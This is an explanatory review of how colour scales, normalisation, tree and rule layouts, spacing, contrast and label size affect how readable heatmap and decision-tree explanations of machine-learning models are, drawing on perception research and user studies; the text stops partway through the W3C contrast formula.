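# How display format and visual design affect the usability of heatmap and decision-tree explanations

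## What heatmap and decision-tree explanations are and how their usability is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many models reach an output through millions of arithmetic steps that nobody can follow, so researchers produce a simpler explanation meant to account for the output. Two of the most common kinds are heatmaps and decision trees. A heatmap colours the parts of an image or text that mattered to the output. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that leads from the facts of a case to a result, and people often write the same logic as if-then rules.

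Displaying a heatmap or decision-tree explanation involves choosing colours, spacing, layout and wording. Usability means how quickly and correctly people can read the explanation, and how much effort the reading takes. Researchers were rather late to study how these design choices affect usability. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, observed that most user studies had kept the display fixed and looked only at how well explanations helped people reason about a model.

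### From attribution scores to a coloured image

An attribution score is a number for how much one part of an input (a pixel, a word, a feature such as income) contributed to a model's output. One way to get such scores is calculus. Suppose an image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, say "gazelle", from an image $x$, and outputs the class with the highest score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, start from the simplest map,

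$$M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x,$$

which holds, for every pixel, how much the gazelle score would move if that pixel changed a tiny bit. Other methods alter patches of the image and record what happens to the output; LIME works that way. Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside the network and gives a coarse map with far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

A colour image holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and many methods return a score for each, which must be merged before the heatmap is drawn. Scores of 3, −3 and 0 average to 0, which makes the pixel look irrelevant, but their largest absolute value is 3, which makes it look important. As Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, taking absolute values also discards the sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or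 against the class.

Now take an image cut into nine squares with one score each, all of them zero or positive:

```
scores          normalised            clamped
0   1   0       0     0.05  0         0     0     0
2   4   3       0.10  0.20  0.15      0.33  1     0.67
0   2   20      0     0.10  1.00      0     0.33  1
```

To normalise, the software divides every score by the largest one, 20, which brings them all between 0 and 1. Next comes clamping. The designer here has picked a lower limit of 0.05 and an upper limit of 0.20; everything at or below the lower limit gets the bottom colour, everything at or above the upper limit gets the top colour, and the scores in between spread evenly over the rest of the scale. The colour scale then turns numbers into colours. On a scale that runs from black through red to yellow, 0 comes out black, 0.33 dark red, 0.67 orange and 1 bright yellow. Finally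 the software stretches the nine squares to the size of the photograph and blends each colour with the pixels underneath. At half opacity, what reaches the eye is half heatmap and half photograph. (Some designers skip the blending and put the two side by side.)

Without clamping, one extreme score would push eight of the nine squares into the bottom fifth of the scale, where they would look nearly black. Smilkov and colleagues found the same problem in real maps, where a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest. They cap scores at the 99th percentile because a map may otherwise turn out almost entirely black. The drawback of capping is that the squares that scored 4 and 20 are now the same yellow.

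Normalising each image separately can hide differences between images. If a second image had scores exactly a tenth as large, dividing by its own maximum would produce the same colours, and a viewer would think the two sets of scores were equal. Tětková and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that detects damaged barley grains. They chose to divide by one number for a whole set of explanations, so that a shade represents the same score for every grain.

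When scores can be negative, the designer must also decide whether to show the sign. A diverging colour scale shows it by giving positive and negative scores different hues, with a neutral colour at zero; the barley maps run from red through white to green. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures by dropping the sign on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, perhaps because the gradients for an object such as a ball change sign depending on whether it is darker or brighter than its background. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

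### One tree, several forms

Here is a small invented tree for loan applications.

```
missed a payment in the past year?
├─ yes: refuse
└─ no: income at least 40,000?
       ├─ yes: approve
       └─ no: has a guarantor?
              ├─ yes: approve
              └─ no: refuse
```

The test at the top is the root. Each answer to a test is a branch, which leads either to another test or to a leaf containing the prediction. This tree has four leaves. The depth of a leaf is the number of branches between it and the root, and the depth of the tree is the depth of its deepest leaf, which is three here.

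An applicant who has missed no payments, earns 32,000 and has a guarantor takes three tests to classify. The answer at the root is "no", which leads to the income test. An income of 32,000 is too low, so the reader goes on to the guarantor test, where "yes" leads to "approve". An applicant with a missed payment needs only one test. Because of this difference, researchers look at question depth as well as the size of the whole tree. Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer a given question.

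Every path from root to leaf is also a rule. There are therefore as many rules as leaves, as Valente, Henriques and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the compromise between accuracy, interpretability and personalization of rule-based machine learning*, spell out, and the loan tree becomes:

1. If the applicant missed a payment, then refuse.
2. If the applicant missed no payment and income is at least 40,000, then approve.
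3. If the applicant missed no payment, income is under 40,000 and there is a guarantor, then approve.
4. If the applicant missed no payment, income is under 40,000 and there is no guarantor, then refuse.

Each condition inside a rule is a predicate. A table can hold the same four rules with every predicate on the same feature in the same column, an arrangement that Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, call feature alignment:

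| Missed payment | Income | Guarantor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | any | any | refuse |
| no | 40,000 or more | any | approve |
| no | under 40,000 | yes | approve |
| no | under 40,000 | no | refuse |

Such conversions are routine in software. For example, the function *sklearn.tree.export_text* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, prints a decision tree as a text report of its rules.

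According to *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto et al., 2025), rule lists, trees and tables can express essentially the same things and differ mostly in syntax. Its example starts with a table of eight rules over three yes-or-no variables. A "don't care" mark, like "any" above, reduces these to four. As an ordered list, the rules fit on one line: if Y is 1, then A; otherwise, if X and Z are both 1, then C; otherwise B. The list is short because each "otherwise" stands for the failure of every earlier condition, which the reader has to keep in mind, so logically equivalent formats may take different amounts of effort to read.

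The equivalence also may not hold for rules that didn't come from a tree. Exactly one of the four loan rules applies to any applicant because the rules came from a tree. Many rule-learning programs produce rule sets directly, and two rules in such a set can cover the same case.

### Content, display and faithfulness

The loan tree, its rules and its table display the same content in three ways. Likewise, a heatmap's content is its scores, while normalisation and every later step are part of the display. Tětková and colleagues show the same explanation of one grain four times, changing only the number they divide the scores by.

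A change in a heatmap's content can easily be mistaken for a change in its display. SmoothGrad, for instance, adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. The result looks cleaner than a raw gradient map, but its scores are also different. An experiment comparing the two would therefore be comparing different content, even if both maps used the same colours.

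A clear display also does not make an explanation true. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation of the prediction. If that explanation is unfaithful, convincing the judge may be the worst possible outcome.

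A heatmap can look convincing without showing what the model relied on. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the process that generated the data. They compare such maps to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a model. A neat outline of a bird can easily be mistaken for the reason a model chose the label "bird". Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the tasks in those tests confounded the results, so some of the conclusions may reflect the tasks more than the methods. The two groups disagree about how to tell a bad method from a good one, but neither thinks that looking at the map is enough.

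An explanation can also be faithful but unreadable, a problem more familiar with trees. A tree that is itself the model is completely faithful, yet *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) acknowledges that deep trees, like linear models with hundreds of features, are no longer very interpretable. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility (how clearly people can see the elements of a display) from readability (how easily they can process its content), and gives a tree with more than twenty nested branches as an example of poor readability. Heatmaps can also be faithful but hard to read. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered specks in a raw gradient map may correctly describe what the network does, in which case smoothing them away could remove accurate information.

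Measuring faithfulness is an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. Most usability studies don't measure it. If people read a heatmap quickly and correctly, that shows the heatmap is readable, but not whether it represents the model accurately.

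### What the studies measure

The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists many outcomes that researchers have measured, including understandability, trust, satisfaction, efficiency and task performance. Studies of display mostly measure six of them.

- Accuracy is the share of questions that people answer correctly. It means little without the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question and 33% with three options.
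- Response time is the number of seconds per question. A short time can come from a clear display or from a person who hardly looked. One entry in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) times how long people took to agree or disagree with the system, and comes with the warning that this does not measure performance.
- Confidence is a person's own rating of how sure they are, on a five-point scale or in per cent.
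- Rated effort comes from a question or a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index. The direction of the scale varies: for Yuan and colleagues, 1 meant high effort and 5 meant low.
- Preference is the display people choose when asked which they would rather have.
- Quality of the final decision is whether people decide the case itself correctly after seeing an AI recommendation and its explanation. Some studies record only how often people follow the recommendation, which is a good thing only when the recommendation is right.

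These outcomes often diverge. Labarta and colleagues had 455 people judge from heatmaps whether a classifier's predictions were correct. Their accuracy averaged 51.4%, barely better than a coin toss, while their confidence averaged 73%.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation by asking people to judge from 24 photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right three times in four, gave a recommendation with a list of the main ingredients for half the meals and with photographs of four similar plates for the other half. Of the 65 people who saw both, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% put more trust in the AI that gave them. But when the AI was wrong, people got the answer right 48% of the time with the lists and 63%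 of the time with the photographs.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the photographs' advantage in helping people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, people scored 81% with the lists and 78% with the photographs, which is not a statistically significant difference. Averaging over the AI's right and wrong answers, weighted by how often each occurred, gives about 73% for the lists and 74% for the photographs. A researcher would therefore have chosen the lists based on preference and the photographs based on how well people caught mistakes, but would have found little difference in overall accuracy.

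The task matters as well. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's decision. This is a proxy task, a simplified laboratory exercise that stands in for real use. This time, 62% preferred the photographs, and accuracy was the same with both explanations. These experiments are good evidence about usability measures, but they don't settle whether pictures work better than words, because a list of ingredients and four similar meals carry different information.

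Different kinds of research answer different questions about display. Theories of perception and comprehension predict which displays people should find hard and why, but the predictions still have to be tested. In a perception experiment, people look at a heatmap and report what they see, which can show whether the heatmap conveys its scores. In a tracing task, people follow a tree or a rule set to an answer the researcher already knows, so this is the cleanest test of speed and correctness. Format comparisons can show whether pictures, tables, text or speech work better, provided the content stays the same. Only decision studies can show whether explanations help people make better use of the AI.

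Interviews can show why a display confuses people, but not how common the confusion is, and being interviewed can change how people read the display. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do the meal task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, the reverse of the online result for the same task. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made people study the explanations more closely.

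## What theories of perception and comprehension predict

Most theories about how people read displays come from research on charts, maps and printed text, and predate explainable AI. An exception is CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), a model that Labarta and colleagues proposed in 2025. It divides reading an explanation into stages, which helps show where each older theory applies.

### The CUE model

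CUE starts with an algorithm that produces an explanation and a display that presents it as a picture, diagram or text. The reader has goals for the explanation, such as finding out why the model made a prediction, and for the task, such as finishing quickly or avoiding mistakes. These goals direct the reader's attention to particular parts of the display.

In perception, the first of three stages, the reader sees the display's elements and tells them apart. In comprehension, the reader works out what those elements represent, which requires some knowledge of the display's conventions. In interpretation, the reader connects the explanation to the model's behaviour, which requires knowledge of the subject, the data and the explanation method.

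Labarta and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that a classifier labels "tench", a freshwater fish. A red patch in the middle of the heatmap catches the reader's eye (perception). Someone who knows how heatmaps work understands that red marks the pixels that supported the label (comprehension). Someone who also knows about the model and its training data can infer how the model recognises a tench (interpretation).

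A property of the explanation supports each stage:

| Property | Stage it supports | Good example | Poor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Perception | A heatmap in strongly contrasting colours, such as red and blue, with sharp boundaries | A heatmap with overlapping pastel shades, such as yellow on white |
| Readability | Comprehension | A decision tree with at most five layers | A decision tree with more than twenty nested branches |
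| Interpretability | Interpretation | A statement that a loan was denied because income was $5,000 below the threshold | A statement that the output "reflects input patterns" |

The five layers are an illustration. Labarta and colleagues cite no source for the number, and their own experiment used only heatmaps.

### Where the limits on tree size come from

Machine-learning papers often give a maximum size for a readable tree or rule. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, state that people can understand rules with a Boolean complexity of up to 5 to 9, depending on ability. Boolean complexity is the number of conditions in the shortest formula that is logically equivalent to a rule. They cite Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) for this limit, but Feldman's paper does not give one.

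Feldman showed people drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shape of their nuclei. People had 10 to 20 seconds to study which amoebas belonged to an invented species, then sorted them from memory. Across 41 kinds of membership rule and 215 participants, accuracy fell steadily as Boolean complexity rose, with no sudden drop at a complexity of five or nine. Complexity and one other factor (people did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species) together accounted for only about half of the variation in performance.

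Feldman's participants had to discover a rule and remember it, whereas someone reading a decision tree can see the rule. Boolean complexity also ignores how a rule is displayed. In the loan example, an applicant qualifies with no missed payments and either a sufficient income or a guarantor. These three conditions give a complexity of 3. The same logic written as four separate rules contains nine predicates but still has a complexity of 3, so the measure can't help a designer choose between the two versions.

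The range of 5 to 9 may really come from George Miller's "magical number seven, plus or minus two". According to *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), Miller observed in 1956 that people can hold about seven chunks of information in immediate memory, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four. A chunk can be large. A chess master sees a familiar arrangement of pieces as one chunk, and an experienced loan officer might likewise treat "no missed payments and a good income" as a single item. A limit on chunks therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on the number of predicates.

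Other size limits also have indirect origins, and none came from timing people on trees of different sizes. *Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")* (2021) argues for small rules because short-term memory may hold only four to seven items. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) allows at most 32 rules of five conditions each, equivalent to a tree of depth five, citing research on how consumers simplify their decisions. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) uses a depth of 10, chosen after a computational analysis. Nemecek and colleagues use a depth of four, partly because such a tree fits on an A4 page. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) conjectures that a limit exists but depends on the group of people reading.

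Cognitive load theory better explains how memory might matter. *Conversational Browsing* (2020) explains that working memory can hold and process only so much at once, so people lose some information when a display presents too much. The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented. If a loan decision depends on three tests, keeping track of those tests is intrinsic load, while searching a page for the next relevant rule is extraneous load.

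A tree diagram can reduce extraneous load because the reader's place in the tree shows the answers so far. A reader who has reached the guarantor test no longer has to remember the result of the income test. With an ordered list of rules joined by "otherwise", the reader has to remember the earlier answers. Cognitive load theory therefore predicts that the choice between a tree and such a list matters little for shallow questions and more as questions get deeper. A study that used only shallow questions could miss the difference.

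### Matching the display to the question

Information-systems researcher Iris Vessey developed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to try to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables kept producing conflicting results. She proposed that graphs suit spatial tasks, which involve relationships and patterns, and tables suit symbolic tasks, which involve specific values. In a passage quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*, Vessey argues that when a display matches the task, readers don't need to transform the information before using it.

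Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested this idea with a graph and a table of bank deposits and withdrawals over a year, both reproduced in *Decision making with visualizations*. Participants preferred tables to graphs, but Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving managers the displays they want would do little to improve their performance, and advised designers to study the task instead.

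Heatmaps, like maps, show which areas are next to each other, whereas a table of scores for numbered image regions does not. In an experiment reported in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, people made faster and more accurate decisions with a map than with a table when the task depended on which areas were adjacent.

Cognitive fit theory predicts that the better display depends on the question. People should answer "Which part of the bird mattered most?" faster with a heatmap, and "Did the beak score more than 0.6?" faster with a table. If the same display were faster for both questions, cognitive fit would be a poor explanation. An experiment that asks only one of these questions can't show which display is better in general.

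### Reading amounts from colour

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, asked how accurately people can read amounts from different visual features. They proposed this order, from most to least accurate:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along separate, non-aligned scales
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

They left hue out because hues have no single obvious order from small to large.

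A heatmap thus uses a visual feature from the bottom of the ranking to show how much each part of an image mattered. It is better at showing *where* the important parts are, since each score appears on the pixels it describes. Cleveland and McGill also warned against treating numerical accuracy as the main purpose of a graph. They wrote that tables would be better for that purpose, and that the strength of graphs is revealing patterns.

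Their experiments tested only part of the ranking. In two experiments, each with 51 people in the final analysis, participants estimated one value as a percentage of another. Average errors were 40% to 250% larger for length than for position, and about twice as large for angles in pie charts as for positions in bar charts. Neither experiment tested shading or colour, which they ranked low based on earlier research and their own reasoning.

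In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 105 people single marks without axes or gridlines and asked for the value of each. Answers were least accurate for luminance (how light or dark a colour is), which supports the old ranking. But they were somewhat more accurate for saturation than for area, and about as accurate for tilt as for position. The comparison may be unfair to colour, because participants used their own uncalibrated screens and the frame around each mark gave them a reference for judging length and position.

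The order also changed with the task. When people judged whether two marks were the same or different, luminance was among the worst features at the dark end of its range and the best near white. Equal steps in score may therefore be easy to distinguish in one part of a colour scale and hard in another.

Theories of perception predict that people will estimate attribution scores more accurately from bars on a common scale than from coloured patches. People may also misjudge scores that a half-transparent heatmap shows by saturation, because the light and dark areas of the photograph beneath show through. They may read the same score differently over a pale sky and over dark feathers. Lee and colleagues found that people judged saturation less accurately when luminance also varied, while varying saturation had little effect on judgements of luminance.

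Placing the heatmap beside the photograph would avoid the blending, but the reader would have to match locations across a gap. According to *An experiment in graphical perception*, the distance between two objects affects how accurately people compare them. A colour legend far from the patch a reader wants to look up could cause the same problem.

### Spacing, grouping and crowding

People see elements that are close together as a group. *PowerPoint® Presentation Flaws and Failures* gives the example "xxx xxx", which looks like two groups of three rather than six separate letters. People also group similar shapes, and lines can divide a table into groups. In a table where each row is a complete rule and each column is a single feature, a designer can use spacing to make the reader group the cells by row or by column.

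Nearness and similarity can conflict, for example when a label in a tree has the colour of the branch it belongs to but sits closer to another. Johansson and Ulrich (2024), in *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups*, found evidence that people process the two kinds of group one after the other, usually starting with nearness. Readers should therefore tend to link the label to the nearer branch at first and take longer to find the right one. The study's experiments used similarity of contrast, so the prediction is less certain for hue.

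Too little space causes a different problem called crowding, in which surrounding clutter stops people from recognising an object. Crowding is strongest away from the point of gaze. In *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023) had people identify the middle one of three letters. The further the letters were from the point of gaze, the more space people needed between them. A straight-line relationship explained 82% of the variation across the 50 people, with 13 measurements for each.

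According to *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, the spacing needed to avoid crowding is about 0.4 to 0.5 times the distance from the point of gaze. If a reader is looking at one test in a tree and the next test is four degrees of visual angle away, that second test's nearest neighbour would have to be 1.6 to 2 degrees from it for the reader to recognise the test without moving their eyes. Doubling the size of the whole tree wouldn't remove the crowding, because both distances would double. Enlarging only the letters wouldn't help either, because crowding depends on the spacing between objects, not their size.

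If the letters are already large enough, moving neighbouring labels apart should help people find the next test more than enlarging the whole tree. This applies to looking ahead, since readers can move their eyes to a crowded label and read it directly. The exact ratio is uncertain. Kurzawski and colleagues put it nearer 0.3 on average across five modern studies, and Coates, Ludowici and Chung (2021), in *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes*, re-examined older data because several factors change it. *Beyond Bouma's window* questions whether nearby objects alone explain crowding and looks at the effects of the wider arrangement.

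### Contrast and the size of labels

Tree labels are text, so older research on reading applies to them fairly directly. Legge, Rubin and Luebker (1987), in *Psychophysics of Reading*, measured how contrast affects reading speed. They defined contrast as

$$C = \frac{L_{max} - L_{min}}{L_{max} + L_{min}},$$

where $L_{max}$ and $L_{min}$ are the luminances of the lighter and darker parts of the display, so that contrast runs from 0 to 1. Five people with normal vision took part. In the main experiment, participants read aloud lines of text that drifted across a screen, and the experimenters increased the speed until mistakes appeared.

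The two readers whose results the paper gives in detail read close to 300 words a minute when the letters were one degree wide, a little over twice the size of newsprint, and the contrast was 0.96. They still read nearly 200 words a minute at a contrast of 0.10, and their speed dropped sharply only below that. When the letters were a quarter as wide, they read just as fast at full contrast, but reducing the contrast to 0.10 made one reader about four times slower and left the other unable to read at all. Dark text on a light background had no consistent advantage over the reverse.

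Legge and Cheung (2004), in *Psychophysics of Reading*, turned such findings into advice for screens. Reading slows down when letters are smaller than about 0.25 degrees, roughly the size of newsprint at 40 cm, or when contrast falls below about 10%. Text that is close to one limit needs to be further above the other. Pale grey labels should therefore slow readers only a little in a small tree with large lettering, but a lot in a big tree shrunk to fit a page.

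The need for legible lettering quickly limits a tree's depth, as a rough calculation shows. A full binary tree of depth five has 32 leaves. Side by side across a landscape A4 page, which is 29.7 cm wide, each leaf gets 0.93 cm. At 40 cm from the eye, a letter of the minimum size takes up about 0.17 cm, so each leaf has room for five letters, too few for a label such as "refuse". At depth four, there are 16 leaves with room for ten letters each. A depth limit based on the A4 page is therefore reasonable for legibility, but it doesn't reflect how much logic people can follow, and a different layout or a larger screen would change it.

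The readers in the 1987 study had good eyesight and read whole sentences, where context helps. Tree labels are often isolated words or abbreviations, so they may need more contrast. Legge and Cheung note that glare, dim light, ageing and eye disease often reduce tolerance of low contrast. *Effects of Aging, Word Frequency, and Text Stimulus Quality on Reading* found that lower text contrast impaired older readers more than young adults.

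### Familiar conventions

CUE includes visualisation literacy, which means knowing what an axis, a colour scale or a branching line conventionally means. This knowledge may matter less for simple judgements of size or position, where Cleveland and McGill found no difference in accuracy between people with and without technical training. But someone who can see that one patch is yellow and another is blue may still not know which colour means "important".

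A familiar display can therefore work better than one that is theoretically superior. For example, a new colour scale might have more even steps than the usual red and blue, but readers who are used to red marking the important parts would have to consult the legend, remember it and resist the old meaning. That extra effort may outweigh the benefit of the even steps. Trees have conventions too, such as putting the root at the top, and a layout that moves the root to save space could slow down people who look for it there.

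Familiarity may help to explain why Cividis, a colour scale designed for people with colour-vision deficiency, did not close the gap in confidence between people with and without visual impairments in Labarta and colleagues' colour experiment. They didn't test this explanation, but a study could do so by giving people practice with both Cividis and a more familiar scale. Any advantage of the familiar scale should shrink with practice if it comes only from familiarity, but persist if it comes from how easily people distinguish the colours.

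### Whether reading runs in one direction

In CUE, reading progresses from perception to comprehension to interpretation, and problems at one stage carry over to the next. Some evidence supports this carry-over. *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision on reading* describes a study of brain activity in which low-contrast text delayed the processing of meaning by about 100 milliseconds. Text that is harder to see can therefore slow understanding even when people can still read it.

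The colour experiment by Labarta and colleagues gives only weak support for the model, though they say it validated the stages. They used people's ratings of effort as a proxy for perception and ratings of confidence as a proxy for comprehension. The only test of interpretation was whether people could tell if the classifier was right, and their accuracy was so close to chance that a poor display could hardly have lowered it.

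They also acknowledge that readers may move back and forth between the stages or simply guess. Moving back and forth is almost unavoidable with decision trees. In the loan tree, a reader has to understand the question at the root and apply it to the applicant before knowing which branch to look at next, so comprehension directs perception, and this repeats at every test. The same can happen with heatmaps, as when a reader notices a bright patch in the background, wonders whether the model relied on the water instead of the fish, and looks again at the edges of the patch.

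Readers who guess skip some of the stages. They may see colour on the fish and decide that the prediction is correct without working out what the colours mean. A more legible heatmap wouldn't necessarily improve that judgement, and might make them more confident in it. CUE also assumes that readers have clear and stable goals, although someone who starts by checking a prediction may end up trying to understand the model. The stages are therefore more useful for locating a problem, such as an illegible label or an unfamiliar colour scale, than for predicting the order in which people read.

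## Experiments on colour and contrast in heatmaps

Most experiments on colour scales have used weather maps, medical scans or invented data. Only one seems to have varied the colour scale of an explanation heatmap, and its results are hard to interpret. For now, the other experiments are a better guide, because explanation heatmaps also use colour to show numbers and people use them for similar tasks, such as finding the highest values or comparing two areas.

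### Rainbow scales and steady lightness

A rainbow scale runs through the hues of the spectrum, usually from blue for low values to red for high ones. Borland and Taylor (2007), in *Rainbow Color Map (Still) Considered Harmful*, found that eight of the nine visualisation programs they checked used one by default, and that 51% of the relevant papers at a visualisation conference between 2001 and 2005 used one. They argued that it should be abandoned, partly because hues have no natural order. People sort grey paint chips by lightness, but they sort red, green, yellow and blue chips in many different ways. Long stretches of a rainbow also have nearly the same luminance, which hides small details because people see fine detail mainly through differences in luminance. Where one hue changes into the next, viewers see an edge that isn't in the data. In an explanation heatmap, such an edge could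 make one important region look like two.

The usual alternative is a scale whose lightness changes steadily from one end to the other, such as plain grey or the black-red-yellow scale in the earlier example of nine squares. MATLAB, a widely used program for technical computing, dropped its rainbow default in 2014 after years of such criticism. Eddins summarises the criticism in *Rainbow Color Map Critiques*.

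Borland and Taylor's article makes its argument without an experiment. Quinan, Padilla and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Examining Implicit Discretization in Spectral Schemes* and found that nobody had tested whether people see bands in rainbow-coloured data. They showed people several datasets in three common rainbow scales and asked them to count the bands and mark the boundaries. Participants largely agreed with one another, so people do see bands. But the same scale produced different bands on different data, in ways that the researchers could not predict. A person who looks at many rainbow heatmaps therefore can't learn where the false edges fall and ignore them.

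Liu and Heer (2018) tested how well people judge distances along a colour scale. A similar question about a heatmap would be whether the wing's score is closer to the beak's or to the sky's. According to Quinan and colleagues, people were slower and made more mistakes with jet, the best-known rainbow scale, than with single-hue scales or non-rainbow scales of several hues. *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* (Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues, 2019) says they did best with scales that change hue and also get steadily lighter or darker, not with plain grey.

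The rainbow does better in some other tasks. Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists’ Objective and Subjective Performance*, tested 39 scientists on maps like those they used at work. Scales with steadily changing lightness helped them judge magnitudes, such as which of two maps had the higher average, but did not help them compare maps place by place. Many still preferred the rainbow. Reda (2022), in *Rainbow Colormaps*, found that a rainbow helped people see the overall structure of the data but made them less sensitive to small local changes.

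Many hues should help most when someone reads a value off a legend, because more distinct colours are easier to match to their place on it. Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow (2018), in *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency*, put the number of distinguishable shades of grey at only about thirty. *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2026) reports a computed test without participants, in which a simulated reader matches each pixel to the closest colour in the legend. A scale with very many hues did best, and grey did poorly because neighbouring shades look too similar. The worst errors came from scales that repeat colours, such as a cyclic scale in which white stood for both the minimum and the maximum. The simulated reader can't be fooled by a false edge, so the test doesn't address Borland and Taylor's main complaint.

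It also assumes a legend, which explanation heatmaps often lack. Without one, readers have to work out the order of the colours from their appearance, which is hard with a rainbow scale.

Defenders of rainbows accept part of this criticism. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) replied to Borland and Taylor in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, objecting that avoiding rainbows has become dogma. A 2024 conference summary of their paper concedes that the classic versions have uneven hues and erratic luminance, but adds that designers can fix both, and can put a particular hue at each key value to make a kind of ruler. Teaching has changed too. Slides for the University of Washington's *CSE442 Color* contrast Liu and Heer's result with a 2021 experiment in which easily named colours helped people tell distributions apart, and conclude that the task matters.

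Some variation in hue seems to help people form quick impressions of a map. *Science in a Blink* (2024) found that scales with varied hues beat greyscale for this purpose, but a full rainbow was no better than milder scales. The effect on speed is less clear. In *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps* (2018), which used three-dimensional displays of nerve fibres, people were slower with multi-hue scales than with grey. Coolwarm, a blue-grey-red scale, was among those with the lowest errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. Mi (2022), in *Colormap-Based Effectiveness of Basic Visualizations*, cites a 2019 experiment by Karim and colleagues in which people were fastest with a blue scale and made the fewest errors with viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to yellow.

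People usually look at an explanation heatmap to find the important parts or to see which of two parts matters more. For these tasks, a scale with a few hues and steadily changing lightness is the safer choice. A rainbow scale makes more sense when people need to look up values and have a legend.

### Which end looks important

Schloss and colleagues tested whether people find a colour scale easier to read when darker means more or when lighter means more. In their first experiment, 30 people looked at grids of coloured squares showing sightings of invented alien animals, with a row for each species and a column for each time of day. They pressed a key to show whether there were more sightings early or late. The legend showed that darker meant more on half of the trials and that lighter meant more on the other half. Each person did 1,600 trials, using white and black backgrounds and four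 scales that changed steadily in lightness, plus jet, which Schloss and colleagues analysed separately because both its ends are dark.

People answered faster when darker colours represented larger values. With a red-to-yellow scale and with "hot", which runs from black through red and yellow to white, this advantage was just as large on a black background as on a white one. This rules out the idea that people simply read the colours that contrast most with the background as "more".

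Results for the grey scale were different. On a white background, people were faster when dark meant more, but on black there was no reliable difference, with a slight trend the other way. Schloss and colleagues explain this through apparent opacity. When a scale fades in a straight line through colour space to the background colour, it appears to vary from solid to transparent, and people read solid as more. The solid end is dark on a white background but light on a black one, where this tendency conflicts with reading dark as more.

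The closer a scale came to such a straight fade, the stronger this effect was, with correlations of 0.97 on white and −0.999 on black. Those correlations come from only four scales, so the effect needed checking in the second experiment. Another 30 people saw fades between black, white and blue on backgrounds of each colour. The results confirmed that people tend to read more opaque colours as meaning more, and that this tendency could cancel or even override their preference for reading darker colours as more.

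Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss (2026) held lightness constant and varied saturation in *Understanding the opaque‑is‑more bias and saturated‑is‑more bias*. The opacity effect remained, and people also expected more saturated colours to represent larger amounts.

The hot scale is popular for explanations, usually with the light end for high scores, although people tend to read dark as more. Even when the high values form a compact hotspot, as they do in many heatmaps, people read dark hotspots faster than light ones. Light hotspots caused little difficulty in the alien-animal experiment, where average accuracy was 97%, but participants had a legend and had to read it on every trial. In older map experiments without a legend, people tended to assume that darker regions had larger quantities. People could therefore misread a heatmap with bright peaks and no legend, as well as read it more slowly.

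Making low scores transparent, so that the strongest colour covers the most important pixels, should match what people expect. The evidence is indirect, because Schloss and colleagues used plain backgrounds, and they note that a see-through layer over a patterned background, such as a photograph, is a different visual situation.

### Hue difference and lightness contrast

The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines define the contrast between two colours as

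$$\frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05},$$

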